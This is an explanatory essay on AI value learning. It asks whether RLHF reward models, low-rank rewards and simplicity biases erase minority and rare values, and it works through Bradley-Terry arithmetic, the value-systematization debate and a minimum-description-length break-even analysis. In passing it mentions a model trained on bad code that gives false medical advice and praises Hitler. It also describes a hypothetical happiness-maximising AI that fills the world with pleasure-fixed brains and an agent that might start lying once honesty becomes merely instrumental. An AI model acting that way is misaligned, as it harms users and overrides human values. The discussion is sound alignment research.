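# Does a preference for simple value representations erase minority and fine-grained values?

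## How AI systems learn values from comparisons, and which values are at risk

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that tries to get AI systems to act on what people want when nobody can write those wants down as a program. The usual method is to ask people many thousands of times which of two answers they prefer, then fit a statistical model to their choices. The model is always simpler than the people it describes. It may give each answer a single score for everyone, describe each person with a few numbers, or summarize a population's views in a page of principles. One worry is that this simplification drops values that few people hold or that matter only occasionally. The usual reply is that nobody could learn anything from such scarce and noisy choices without simplifying to some degree.

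The best-known version of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that most never define "value" and use "preferences" as a stand-in. For a system trained this way, a value is in practice whatever regularly affects which answer a person chooses.

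### From a choice to a score

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reasonable person might want a reply that affirms their faith, while another might want a secular reminder that healing takes time. To gather data, a developer has the chatbot write two replies and asks a rater to pick one.

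Picking the better of two replies is much easier than writing one, which is a large part of the method's appeal, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But a pick shows only which of the two replies the rater preferred, and both may be poor. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer the winner, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually discard the strength and keep only two labels, "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the strength for its Llama 2 model, requiring a wider gap in score where raters felt strongly. It dropped the feature for Llama 3, Lambert notes, because the gains had dwindled. On average, discarding the strength of preferences seems to have done little harm.

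What remains of the rater's judgment is a prompt x, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for reply y to prompt x. To connect numbers with choices, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 statistics paper. It assumes that the chance of preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

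P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies.

Training then minimises a loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

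loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the rater's choice. Suppose the secular reply scores 2 points higher than the religious one. The loss is 0.13 if the rater picks the secular reply and 2.13 if the rater picks the religious one. Each comparison also pulls the gap between the two scores toward the rater's choice, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the other reply. That force is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. If 80% of raters pick the secular reply, the pulls balance when the model also predicts 80%, at a gap of log 4, or about 1.39 points. The choices of the other 20% keep the gap from growing wider.

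### From a score to a different answer

The chatbot has not changed yet. In the last step it writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high scorers more probable. If this goes too far the text falls apart into repetition or nonsense, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the chatbot as it was before this step (the reference model). The usual penalty, still the most popular in 2026 according to Lambert, is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training aims for the highest average score minus β times that penalty, and the best possible result has an exact form:

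π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model's probability of giving reply y, π is the new probability, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. The smaller β is, the more steeply the factor grows.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the chatbot directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that both methods still make the main simplification of assuming a single reward function for the entire population.

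### Three kinds of value at risk

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzes what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when the PRISM survey asked them how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value reached 25%. Many values came up only rarely. For example, eleven people asked for care for the environment, and five asked for something coded as devoutness. These were quick answers of about 40 words, so a person who left a value out may still hold it, and two human coders agreed only moderately on which values an answer contained. The percentages are therefore rough, but the answers still provide good examples of the values people want in an AI.

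Here, a minority value is a preference held by only a small share of the people whose judgments the system learns from, or ought to learn from. For example, one survey respondent wanted replies "that align with my religious viewpoints". People who share a minority value need not form a demographic group. In the same survey, 76 people objected to chatbots that imitate humans, while 131 asked for chatbots that do, and those who find humanlike chatbots creepy may have nothing else in common.

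Other values may be nearly universal but rarely come up. For example, one respondent asked that the chatbot encourage users to seek help if they show signs of strong psychological distress. Hardly anyone would object, but acute distress is uncommon, so a dataset drawn from everyday use will contain few comparisons that depend on it.

People also make exceptions to general rules. One person wrote that a chatbot "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked"; another wanted no abusive language unless the user expressly requests it. A reward model that has learned the rule but missed the exception will still predict most choices correctly, so the mistake barely lowers its average accuracy. Exceptions and values for rare situations are both fine-grained, because they apply only in particular circumstances or draw distinctions that a general rule ignores. A value can be both fine-grained and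 held by a minority, like the wish for religious comfort in grief.

### Where simplicity enters

Simplification happens at several points, and a system may combine them.

- The reward is a single number. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, lists some of what that number has to stand for: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and even the interface the rater used.
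- The data usually carry no record of who chose. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write each entry of a personal dataset as a prompt, a preferred reply, a dispreferred reply and a user u. The standard dataset drops the u, and the score that developers fit to it is a pooled reward. Outsiders often cannot restore what is missing: many open preference datasets do not release rater identities, according to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis showing that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting on their raters' backgrounds.
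- Methods that do give each person a reward often assemble it from a few shared parts. In a low-rank reward, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes it, everyone's reward is a weighted mix of the same few functions, and a short list of weights is all that sets one person apart from another.
- Neural networks tend to settle on simple functions when several fit the data. This simplicity bias comes with ordinary training, whether or not anyone wants it. (One way to make "simple" precise is description length, the number of bits it takes to write a model down.)
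- A written summary may take the place of many judgments. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI judges replies against a short list of principles, one of which, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale observe, covers most of the world's population with the phrase "a non-western audience". A value profile does the same job for one person, in a short text inferred from that person's ratings.

### Three ways to lose a value

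A preference for simplicity is only one possible reason a value is missing from a chatbot's answers. The most straightforward alternative is a shortage of data. According to *PAFO* (2026), a reward model that learns from mixed data tends to pick up the majority's preferences. The paper's method continues training on the minority's choices to capture their preferences better. More data fixes this kind of loss only if it includes enough of the minority's choices.

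Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied widely, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. Replies in English from 21 language models were nearly all secular and self-expressive. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained a traditional reply, and 30% contained one that stressed security. If none of the replies mentions faith, raters cannot choose one that does, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not help. Asking a single model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, and in training it worked better than sampling from all 21 models. Reinforcement learning can also create a shortage of relevant comparisons, because it may lead the chatbot to styles of reply that were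 rare in the original ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the reward model may have to extrapolate in such cases.

Other values are lost however much data is collected, because the model cannot represent them. Suppose raters compare three replies to the grieving user, one secular, one mixed and one religious. If 80% firmly prefer them in that order and 20% firmly prefer the reverse, every pair splits 80 to 20. But odds multiply under a Bradley-Terry model, so odds of 4 to 1 for secular over mixed and 4 to 1 for mixed over religious imply 16 to 1 for secular over religious, which is 94%. No three scores can reproduce all three 80-20 splits. Shirali and colleagues prove the general result that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several. They also show that no number of anonymous choices is enough to determine the average of people's rewards.

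A pooled reward model can distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split, since unanimity produces a wide gap between two scores and an even split produces none. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues otherwise, at least if taken literally. But the model cannot distinguish a bitterly divided public from one that does not care, because the gap is the same in both cases.

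The problem does not affect all three kinds of value equally. A standard reward model receives the whole prompt, so it can in principle represent "unless otherwise asked", because the request is in the text. It can also represent a user's distress if the user mentions it. When values like these are lost, the more likely cause is a lack of examples or the network's simplicity bias. But a preference that depends on who is choosing may not appear in the prompt at all, which makes it a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but never reaches the reward model.

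Dong and colleagues tested whether reward models fail some users because they have too little data or because they cannot represent individual preferences. In one dataset, the eight "users" were existing reward models with different preferences, and one of them agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The standard reward model failed for this user, while a model trained only on that user's choices succeeded. In a second synthetic dataset, designed to have disagreement on nearly every item, more data did not help two of the personalisation methods, because neither could learn individual preferences from that dataset at all. The differences were smaller with real raters. In a dataset of five people comparing summaries of Reddit posts, the majority vote matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time. Nearly all the methods performed about equally there, because a model that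 cannot represent individual preferences loses little when people mostly agree.

The reward model can represent a value accurately and the chatbot can still almost never express it, because the final training step amplifies the majority's preference. In the earlier example, raters split 80 to 20 between two replies, and the reward model captured that split correctly as a gap of log 4. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out how the final training step changes such a split. If the reference model was equally likely to give either reply, the formula for π raises the odds of 4 to 1 to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, at the upper end of the range they report as typical, the odds become 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one, so the chatbot gives the majority's reply 99.9999% of the time.

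That figure applies to perfect optimisation, which real training only approaches. Some tilt towards the majority is also useful, because some of the disagreement between raters is error. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues accept that much of this is probably noise. Favouring the majority reduces that noise, but it also suppresses minority views where the disagreement reflects religion or politics.

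Picking one winner can even discard replies that most people would have accepted. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if one means Malaya and 1963 if one means the present federation. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three replies to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt marking each reply as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three judges accepted a reply other than the winner. However, 625 of the 963 judgments, or 65%, were acceptances, and scattering acceptances at random at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The 79% therefore mostly reflects how often people accepted these replies, and it is weak evidence for the distinct cultural viewpoints that the researchers see behind it. It does show how much a forced choice leaves out, since a rater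 who finds all three replies acceptable can still name only one winner.

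## Why some researchers expect or want values to have a simple form

Scarce and noisy data give developers a practical reason to keep reward models simple. Some researchers go further and argue that human values can be reduced to a few quantities, or that a mind that thinks about its values will tend to simplify them. If so, a simple model might lose very little. Other researchers think that values have no short description, and two of them have proved that a preference for simplicity cannot by itself separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

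### Values as a few dimensions

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 post on LessWrong (a forum for discussing AI alignment), makes the most direct case for simple values. It argues that evolution could steer behaviour only through a small number of narrow channels in the brain, so human motivation comes down to a few quantities. According to the post, this compression is what lets an AI learn human values, despite the common worry that they are too complicated and inconsistent, and the inconsistency is a side effect of it.

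The post's numbers come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a program that learns a task, such as driving, by watching an expert. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as whether the car has just hit another one, and that the program has to cope without knowing the weights. To come within ε of the expert's total reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to watch m demonstrations, where

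m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k / δ)

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead rewards count, roughly 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, then compares simple values (10 features) with complex ones (1,000). The formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps | 1.2 million | 212 million |
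| About 100 steps | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples. A bottleneck would cut that number by a factor of 177.

The formula cannot support that conclusion, because Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough but did not prove that fewer would fail. A later analysis also removes most of the gap between the two columns. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire proved a similar guarantee in which the number of features appears only inside the logarithm. Under their formula, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 1.8. They believed the improvement also applies to the 2004 algorithm, citing a personal communication from Abbeel.

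The figure of 21 billion also assumes a very strict target. The ε of 0.1 is an absolute amount of reward, not a 10% tolerance as the post describes it, and total reward over the longer horizon can reach 100. Allowing an error of 10% of that maximum lowers the figure for 1,000 features to about 2 million.

So values could have many dimensions and still be learnable in Abbeel and Ng's weak sense. The program only has to earn about as much reward as the expert, and they note that it may never recover the expert's actual reward function. If a feature is so rare that it adds less than ε to the expected total reward, the program can ignore it and still meet the guarantee. The method also assumes that someone has already listed all the relevant features.

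The post suggests a more direct test but doesn't run it. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that.

Training a language model to write bad code can also lead it to give false medical advice and support Hitler. Researchers can often control this change by turning up or down one or a few directions, or patterns, in the model's internal activity. One commenter inferred from this that a model's whole understanding of morality occupies a very small space.

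Another commenter objected that such a direction only points to a concept the model has already learned. A model probably has one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with a single 16-bit number. The first commenter conceded that the model's conception of goodness must be in the weights that the direction acts on, and suggested that a decent approximation fits into 8 gigabytes, the size of a small model. Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, enough to hold a very complicated idea of goodness.

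The objection is a good reason to measure the number of dimensions values have separately from the length of their description. A model might place every action on a single scale from bad to good, yet need millions of bits to determine where each action belongs, including the exceptions.

A shared direction can be a sign of lost detail. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic good. In some models, moral value influenced the other two more than it does in people's judgments. Suppressing the activity associated with morality corrected this.

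### Minds that simplify their own values

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that simplification may happen later, in a mind that already has many values. His 2023 essay *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they recast Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians, his clearest example of this happening with values, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring primarily about maximizing welfare.

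Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the wish to keep one's current values. For example, someone might believe that lying is wrong and that hurting people is wrong, but have no procedure for cases where the truth hurts. They may also be unsure what counts as a lie. They can keep caring about both rules for their own sake, but then many cases will have no clear answer. They could instead adopt a broader value, such as welfare, that settles these cases, but then honesty would matter only as a means to that value, and they might start lying whenever it is useful.

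A value that doesn't fit the new scheme could be lost entirely. Suppose an agent has ten values, each of which takes 100 bits to describe, and nine of them turn out to be special cases of one 100-bit rule. The remaining value's share of the total description length rises from 10% to 50%, so the agent could halve the total by dropping it. Ngo describes this possibility for an agent with N values, and suggests that a neural network might drop such a value by pruning circuits it no longer uses.

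Nothing obviously forces a mind to simplify its values. One commenter asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about W instead, just because W is a simpler summary of them. It could use W as a shortcut and check now and then that X, Y and Z were still doing well. To replace them, it would need a desire for simplicity strong enough to outweigh the values it already has, and since "the simplest values are no values," such a desire has no natural stopping point.

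Ngo answered that most agents do value simplicity, and that any agent with an incomplete picture of the world will meet cases its old values don't settle. That is a good reason for an agent to clarify its values, but it can do so without making them simpler. As another commenter pointed out, a person can resolve a conflict between two rules by adding a special case in which the first rule takes priority. As experts learn, their rules often become more fine-grained and full of exceptions. Ngo himself notes that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and he calls the idea very speculative.

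Limited memory gives people one reason to simplify. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) reported six experiments with students at Berkeley. In the two main ones, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct press earned a point. In others, a correct press brought up an abstract image that had just been labelled "goal" on the screen, and a wrong press brought up a "nongoal" image.

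The first experiment, with 54 participants, varied the number of goal images in a round from one to four. People learned less well as the number rose, even though they had to remember only one goal at a time. Interference between the images could have caused this, so the second experiment, with 51 participants, kept the number constant. It used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. In some rounds a single feature marked the goals (for example, all of them were filled in), while in others people had to consider all three. People learned the keys more accurately when one feature was enough. They also recognised the goals better, but the size of that advantage did not significantly predict how much better they learned.

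Molinaro and Collins suggest that people compress a stable goal into a short rule and move it to long-term memory, which frees attention for learning. In another experiment, showing the goals more often did not help when there were too many to hold in memory. The researchers compare the process to "value capture", in which people drift toward simple metrics at the expense of the richer values behind them.

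However, the participants in Molinaro and Collins's experiments lost nothing by simplifying. When one feature marked the goals, the other two were irrelevant, so the short rule was also exact. Molinaro and Collins leave open whether people who simplify a goal too far then misjudge new cases, as would happen with an exception to the simplified rule. The participants also pursued artificial goals that they had not chosen. The experiments are good evidence that simple goals are easier to pursue, but much weaker evidence that people's own values become simple.

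Ngo expects the pressure to simplify to be weaker in AI systems, because brains are much more limited in size and data than neural networks. So far researchers have mostly measured coherence, or how well a model's preferences fit together. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that language models' preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied details of the statements models evaluated and found less coherence than earlier work suggested. Reasoning seemed to matter more than size. The smallest model scored 58.2% with reasoning on, while two larger ones scored 54.1% and 41.3% with it off.

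A model's values could be coherent without being simple, because the model could apply a long list of exceptions with perfect consistency. *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*, a research proposal, calls for measuring systematization itself. Its author does not think that value drift is a real problem in current models.

### Values with no short core

Many alignment researchers have long assumed the opposite of the bottleneck argument. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes an AI that must do the right thing without learning anything more from people. Its thesis is that the AI's goals would have to contain a lot of information, and that no short program could specify them.

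Arbital's main illustration is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These values don't seem to reduce to one another. For example, a little more freedom may make people happier, so an AI that cared only about happiness might sometimes give them more freedom. But a powerful one could produce far more happiness by creating vast numbers of brains fixed at maximum pleasure, with no freedom.

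In Arbital's view, learning facts differs from learning values because it has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. A mind that masters this for one kind of question can apply it to others, which is how humans, who evolved to find fruit, could work out the motions of the planets. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on some kinds of moral problem may still fail on others.

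Arbital adds that values may be fragile. If a full description of a worthwhile life took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. The missing bytes might specify that someone has to be conscious to enjoy that life. An AI could try to learn the description from examples, but it can learn a distinction only if some of the examples depend on it. For instance, if no comparison involves a severely distressed user, the data cannot show whether a chatbot should urge such users to seek help.

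One of Arbital's arguments is weak because it compares human values to random data, while values come from genes and culture, which both have plenty of structure. Arbital argues that almost no string of 1,000 random bytes can be shortened by even 10 bytes, so we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail too. A commenter on *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* asked a related question: how can values be so complex if the genome is so small that their innate sources can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of crude face detectors? The reply was that this question needed a whole essay, or several.

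A comment on the bottleneck post gives at least a partial answer. What a mind learns depends on its experience as well as its reward function, and a lifetime of experience contains an enormous amount of information. So a short reward function in the brain would not guarantee simple values, just as a simple training objective does not keep a neural network from learning complicated things.

A more serious challenge to the thesis is that the length of a description depends on the concepts one already has. Ngo argues that values are simple for an agent if the concepts it uses to understand the world make them easy to express. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about love, freedom and honour, so it may need only a few more bits to specify them as goals. That makes widely discussed values much easier to learn than the thesis might suggest. Values that people seldom write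 about benefit less, because the model may not already have concepts for them.

### Telling values from mistakes

A more basic problem is that people do not always choose what they want. If a rater nearly always picks the longer of two replies, we can't tell from her choices whether she values detail or is skimming and mistaking length for quality.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a general model of how a person's wants relate to their behaviour. The person's policy, π, is what they would do in every possible situation. Their reward function, R, represents what they want, and their planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and lapse of attention. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so p(R) = π. To help the person, an AI has to work backwards from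 π to R.

To make things as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann let the AI know π perfectly, so more observation cannot help. Even then, every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π anyway. The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. But three absurd explanations are also very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour regardless (a reward of zero everywhere).
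- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds (a reward of 1 for the action they take and 0 for any other).
- The person wants the reverse, and always picks the worst available action.

To see why these are so simple, let K stand for the length of the shortest program that describes something. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate it, since one only has to apply p to R. Describing the pair therefore takes at least about as many bits as describing π alone:

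K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

Conversely, a few lines of code are enough to build each absurd pair from π:

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together, these mean that an absurd pair is at most slightly longer than the true one. The same is true of a pair that reverses the true reward. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite of R and the planner pursues the opposite of what they want. The two reversals cancel out, and adding them takes very little code. In the example, the rater would hate detailed replies and reliably choose them.

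The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which basic operations such as a double negation are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe the true pair is much longer than the absurd ones, but they argue for this rather than prove it. A true account would have to specify the strength of every human bias. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

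The shortest description of human behaviour may be an account of what people want and how they pursue it. The true pair would then be about as short as the absurd ones, and possibly slightly shorter. Formal versions of Occam's razor typically halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description, so if the true pair were ten bits shorter than a given rival, it would be about a thousand times more likely. But nobody has shown that it is shorter by any such margin.

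Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs some assumptions about what people are likely to want and what mistakes they make, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. Reward models have such an assumption built in, because the Bradley-Terry model they use treats raters' mistakes as random. If most raters mistake length for quality, the error is systematic, and the reward model will learn it as a value.

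Disagreement between raters is similarly ambiguous. When 80% pick a secular reply and 20% a religious one, a fifth of them may have different values, or they may all prefer the secular reply and choose wrongly a fifth of the time. Without a record of who chose what, both explanations fit that comparison equally well, and the second is simpler.

### What this means for rare and minority values

If the bottleneck argument is right, a simple representation can preserve a minority value that is an unusual mix of things everyone cares about to some degree, but it would lose a value that needs its own dimension. The wish for religious comfort, for example, might combine common likings for tradition and warmth in rare proportions. Low-rank rewards also rely on individual values being mixes of shared dimensions. However, the post is about how many dimensions human motivation has, and it is a further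 assumption that everyone shares the same ones.

In Ngo's account, a value's survival depends less on how many people hold it than on how well it fits with other values. A value that nearly everyone holds could be lost if it is hard to express in terms of the others, while a rare one could gain support from a general rule. For example, a commenter on the proposal to study systematization describes someone who feels bad when people and some animals suffer. That person may sum this up as disliking the suffering of any being, and eventually start to feel bad for shrimp. Because this kind of change can happen after training, a balanced dataset would not necessarily prevent it.

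The complexity thesis gives less reason to expect general rules to capture values. If values consist of many independent facts, examples of common values are little help in learning rare ones, and each exception needs its own evidence. Collecting that evidence may take a lot of effort, but it should make it possible to learn the exceptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that observing more behaviour won't be enough to identify some values. An AI still needs an assumption to decide whether unusual choices express a value or a mistake, no matter how many it observes, and people's assumptions differ. The paper cites a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Members of a minority are therefore at particular risk of having their values treated as mistakes if the people who decide what counts as a mistake come from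 the majority.

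## When a rule for a minority or a rare case is worth its description length

The minimum description length principle (MDL) gives a way to decide how much evidence an exception needs, measured in bits. It treats a model as a way of compressing data, and the best model is the one for which the model and the compressed data together take the fewest bits to write down. A rule for a minority makes the model longer, so by this standard it is worth including only if it shortens the record of people's choices by more than its own length.

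### Counting choices in bits

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a list of which reply each rater picked. Bob already has the prompts and the replies. If they share a model that gives a choice probability q, the best code uses −log₂ q bits for that choice, so likely choices take fewer bits than unlikely ones. Under a model that gives reply A a probability of 80%, an A takes 0.32 bits and a B takes 2.32. If raters do pick A 80% of the time, the average is 0.72 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit without a model.

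Developers already compute the code length of the raters' choices, because it is the loss they minimise when training a reward model. The loss uses natural logarithms, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) write in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model that predicts labels well can also encode them compactly.

Using the wrong probabilities wastes bits, and the KL divergence is the average number wasted per choice. Say that a minority picks A only 20% of the time, but Alice encodes their choices with the majority's 80%. Each choice then costs her 1.92 bits on average when 0.72 would have been enough:

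KL = 0.2 · log₂(0.2 / 0.8) + 0.8 · log₂(0.8 / 0.2) = −0.4 + 1.6 = 1.2 bits

Bob needs the model too. In a two-part code, Alice sends the model first and the N choices after it:

total length = L(model) + N × (average bits per choice)

The length of the model stays the same however much data there is, while the length of the data encoded with it grows with the number of comparisons. When there are few comparisons, the model's length dominates, so a simple model gives the shortest total. As comparisons accumulate, even a small saving per choice can add up to more than the extra length of a more complex model.

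### The break-even point

An exception that costs L bits is worth adding once N times the saving per comparison exceeds L. If a small group makes up a share p of the comparisons, only that share benefits, and each of its comparisons saves about KL bits. So the exception pays when

N > L / (p × KL), approximately

Suppose the majority picks A on some question 80% of the time, and the minority picks it 20% of the time. The model's input shows who belongs to the minority, and describing the exception takes 200 bits, as much as 25 characters of ordinary computer text.

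If the minority makes up 10% of the raters, A wins 74% of all comparisons, and the best single rule predicts that rate. Encoding each comparison takes 0.827 bits with this shared rule and 0.722 bits with separate rules for the two groups. Adding the exception therefore saves 0.105 bits per comparison, which makes up for the exception's own length after about 1,900 comparisons, 190 of them from the minority. About an eighth of the saving comes from the majority, because the shared rule's predictions for them were also slightly off.

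| Who holds the value, and when it matters | Bits wasted per comparison | Comparisons needed | From the minority, where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people, always | 0.105 | 1,900 | 190 |
| 1% of people, always | 0.0118 | 16,900 | 170 |
| 10% of people, in 1% of cases | 0.0012 | 167,000 | 170 |

In the last row, everyone picks A 80% of the time except in the rare situation, where the minority differs. If the model already had a separate percentage for that situation, the figure would be about 191,000, because the shared rule would have moved partway towards the minority there. The simple formula gives 1,667 comparisons for the first row, which is somewhat too few for the same reason, but it is nearly exact for the other two.

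The right-hand column hardly changes. A rare value needs about 170 relevant comparisons, and the totals are huge because those comparisons seldom turn up by chance. If a developer recruited half the raters from the minority, the rule would be worth its description length after about 720 comparisons, however rare the group is in the population.

How strongly the minority disagrees also matters. If members of a 10% minority picked A 60% of the time instead of 20%, it would take about 15,000 comparisons for a separate rule to be worth its description length, nearly eight times as many. A group that leans the same way as everyone else, but less firmly, is much harder to detect than one that wants the opposite.

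When the group or the situation is visible, a preference for short descriptions only delays the exception. But if developers train a model once on a fixed dataset, a long enough delay means the model never learns it. With 10,000 comparisons, an MDL learner would have learned the exception for the 10% group but not the one for the 1% group. Its developers might never notice, because adding the second exception raises accuracy only from 79.4% to 80% when the learner predicts each rater's likelier choice. For the value in the last row, accuracy rises from 79.94% to 80%. Donoway and colleagues derive the same proportionality for learning in general, showing that a rule that saves Δ bits per case on a share π of cases improves the average by only π × Δ.

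Fine-grained values also tend to be numerous. Donoway and colleagues compare such tasks to collecting a full set of coupons at random. If 100 situations were equally common, it would take about 520 comparisons on average to see each one at least once, let alone 170 times.

### Why exceptions should cost something

Statisticians who search data for unusual groups have good reasons to count an exception's description length against it. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) presents an algorithm that searches a table for groups whose outcomes differ from the average, and it scores each candidate group with a published version of the threshold above. The score is the number of cases the group covers times the KL divergence, minus both the bits needed to describe the group and a penalty for estimating its percentages.

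In one of its examples, a table of cars with 17 variables, the group is heavy cars that get at most 8 kilometres to the litre in town. Describing this group takes 16 bits when it is the only one on the list. If a 10% minority were equally easy to describe, the exception in the worked example would be worth its description length after about 150 comparisons, 15 of them from the minority.

But there are roughly 65,000 possible descriptions of that length, and some of them will fit 15 choices well by luck. The paper compares this to significance testing, where someone who tests 100 false hypotheses at the 5% level can expect about five to pass. The penalty for description length corrects for all the groups the algorithm could have tried. Without it, a model would infer many minority preferences that nobody holds.

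Even a rule with a short description needs a reasonable number of cases to support it. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) left out groups with fewer than 50 training cases in one of its comparisons because estimates of their KL divergence varied too much. If a group makes up 1% of raters, getting 50 cases from it takes about 5,000 comparisons.

A more serious gap in the arithmetic is that code length reflects how often something happens but not how much it matters. The survey respondent, for example, wanted chatbots to encourage severely distressed users to seek help. If such users appear in one comparison in 10,000, and an exception for them saves the same 1.2 bits each time, adding it shortens the total code only after about 1.7 million comparisons. An exception about puns with the same frequency, savings and description length would need just as many. A developer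 can give some comparisons more weight or deliberately collect more of them, but somebody has to decide which ones deserve it, because the data can't determine that.

### When the record does not show who chose

So far, the model had data on which raters belonged to the minority. If the record is anonymous and has only one choice per person, there is no way to tell from it whether a minority exists, as with the 80–20 split between secular and religious replies. A 74% share for A fits a single rate for everyone exactly as well as it fits two groups. Describing a second group therefore lengthens the model without shortening the encoding of the data, however many comparisons are collected.

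Linking two choices by the same person can reveal a minority, even if nobody knows who the person is. Suppose each rater answers two questions of the same kind. If everyone had the same 74% chance of picking A, 6.8% of raters would pick B both times. With a 10% minority that favors B, 10% of raters would pick B both times, and each of them would have a 64% chance of belonging to the minority.

Each person provides only about 0.019 bits of information. A 200-bit exception would still become worth its description length, but only after roughly 10,300 people and 20,600 comparisons, compared with 1,900 when membership is visible.

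Two choices per person may not reveal the kind of disagreement. If half the people pick A 92% of the time and the other half pick it 56% of the time, the population has the same 74% overall and the same 10% who pick B twice, yet neither half leans towards B. A third choice separates the two cases, since 5.8% of people would pick B three times if there were a small opposed minority, and 4.3% if there were two halves that both favour A.

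Aiyer and Shao (2026) generalise this in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* They want to rank AI models by how useful they are to people on average, with no restriction on how users and tasks differ. If each user judges the same pair d times for the same task, the data determine the first d moments of the choice rates, meaning the averages of the rate, its square, and so on up to its dth power. Two populations that share those moments look identical in the data, even if a different model is better on average in each.

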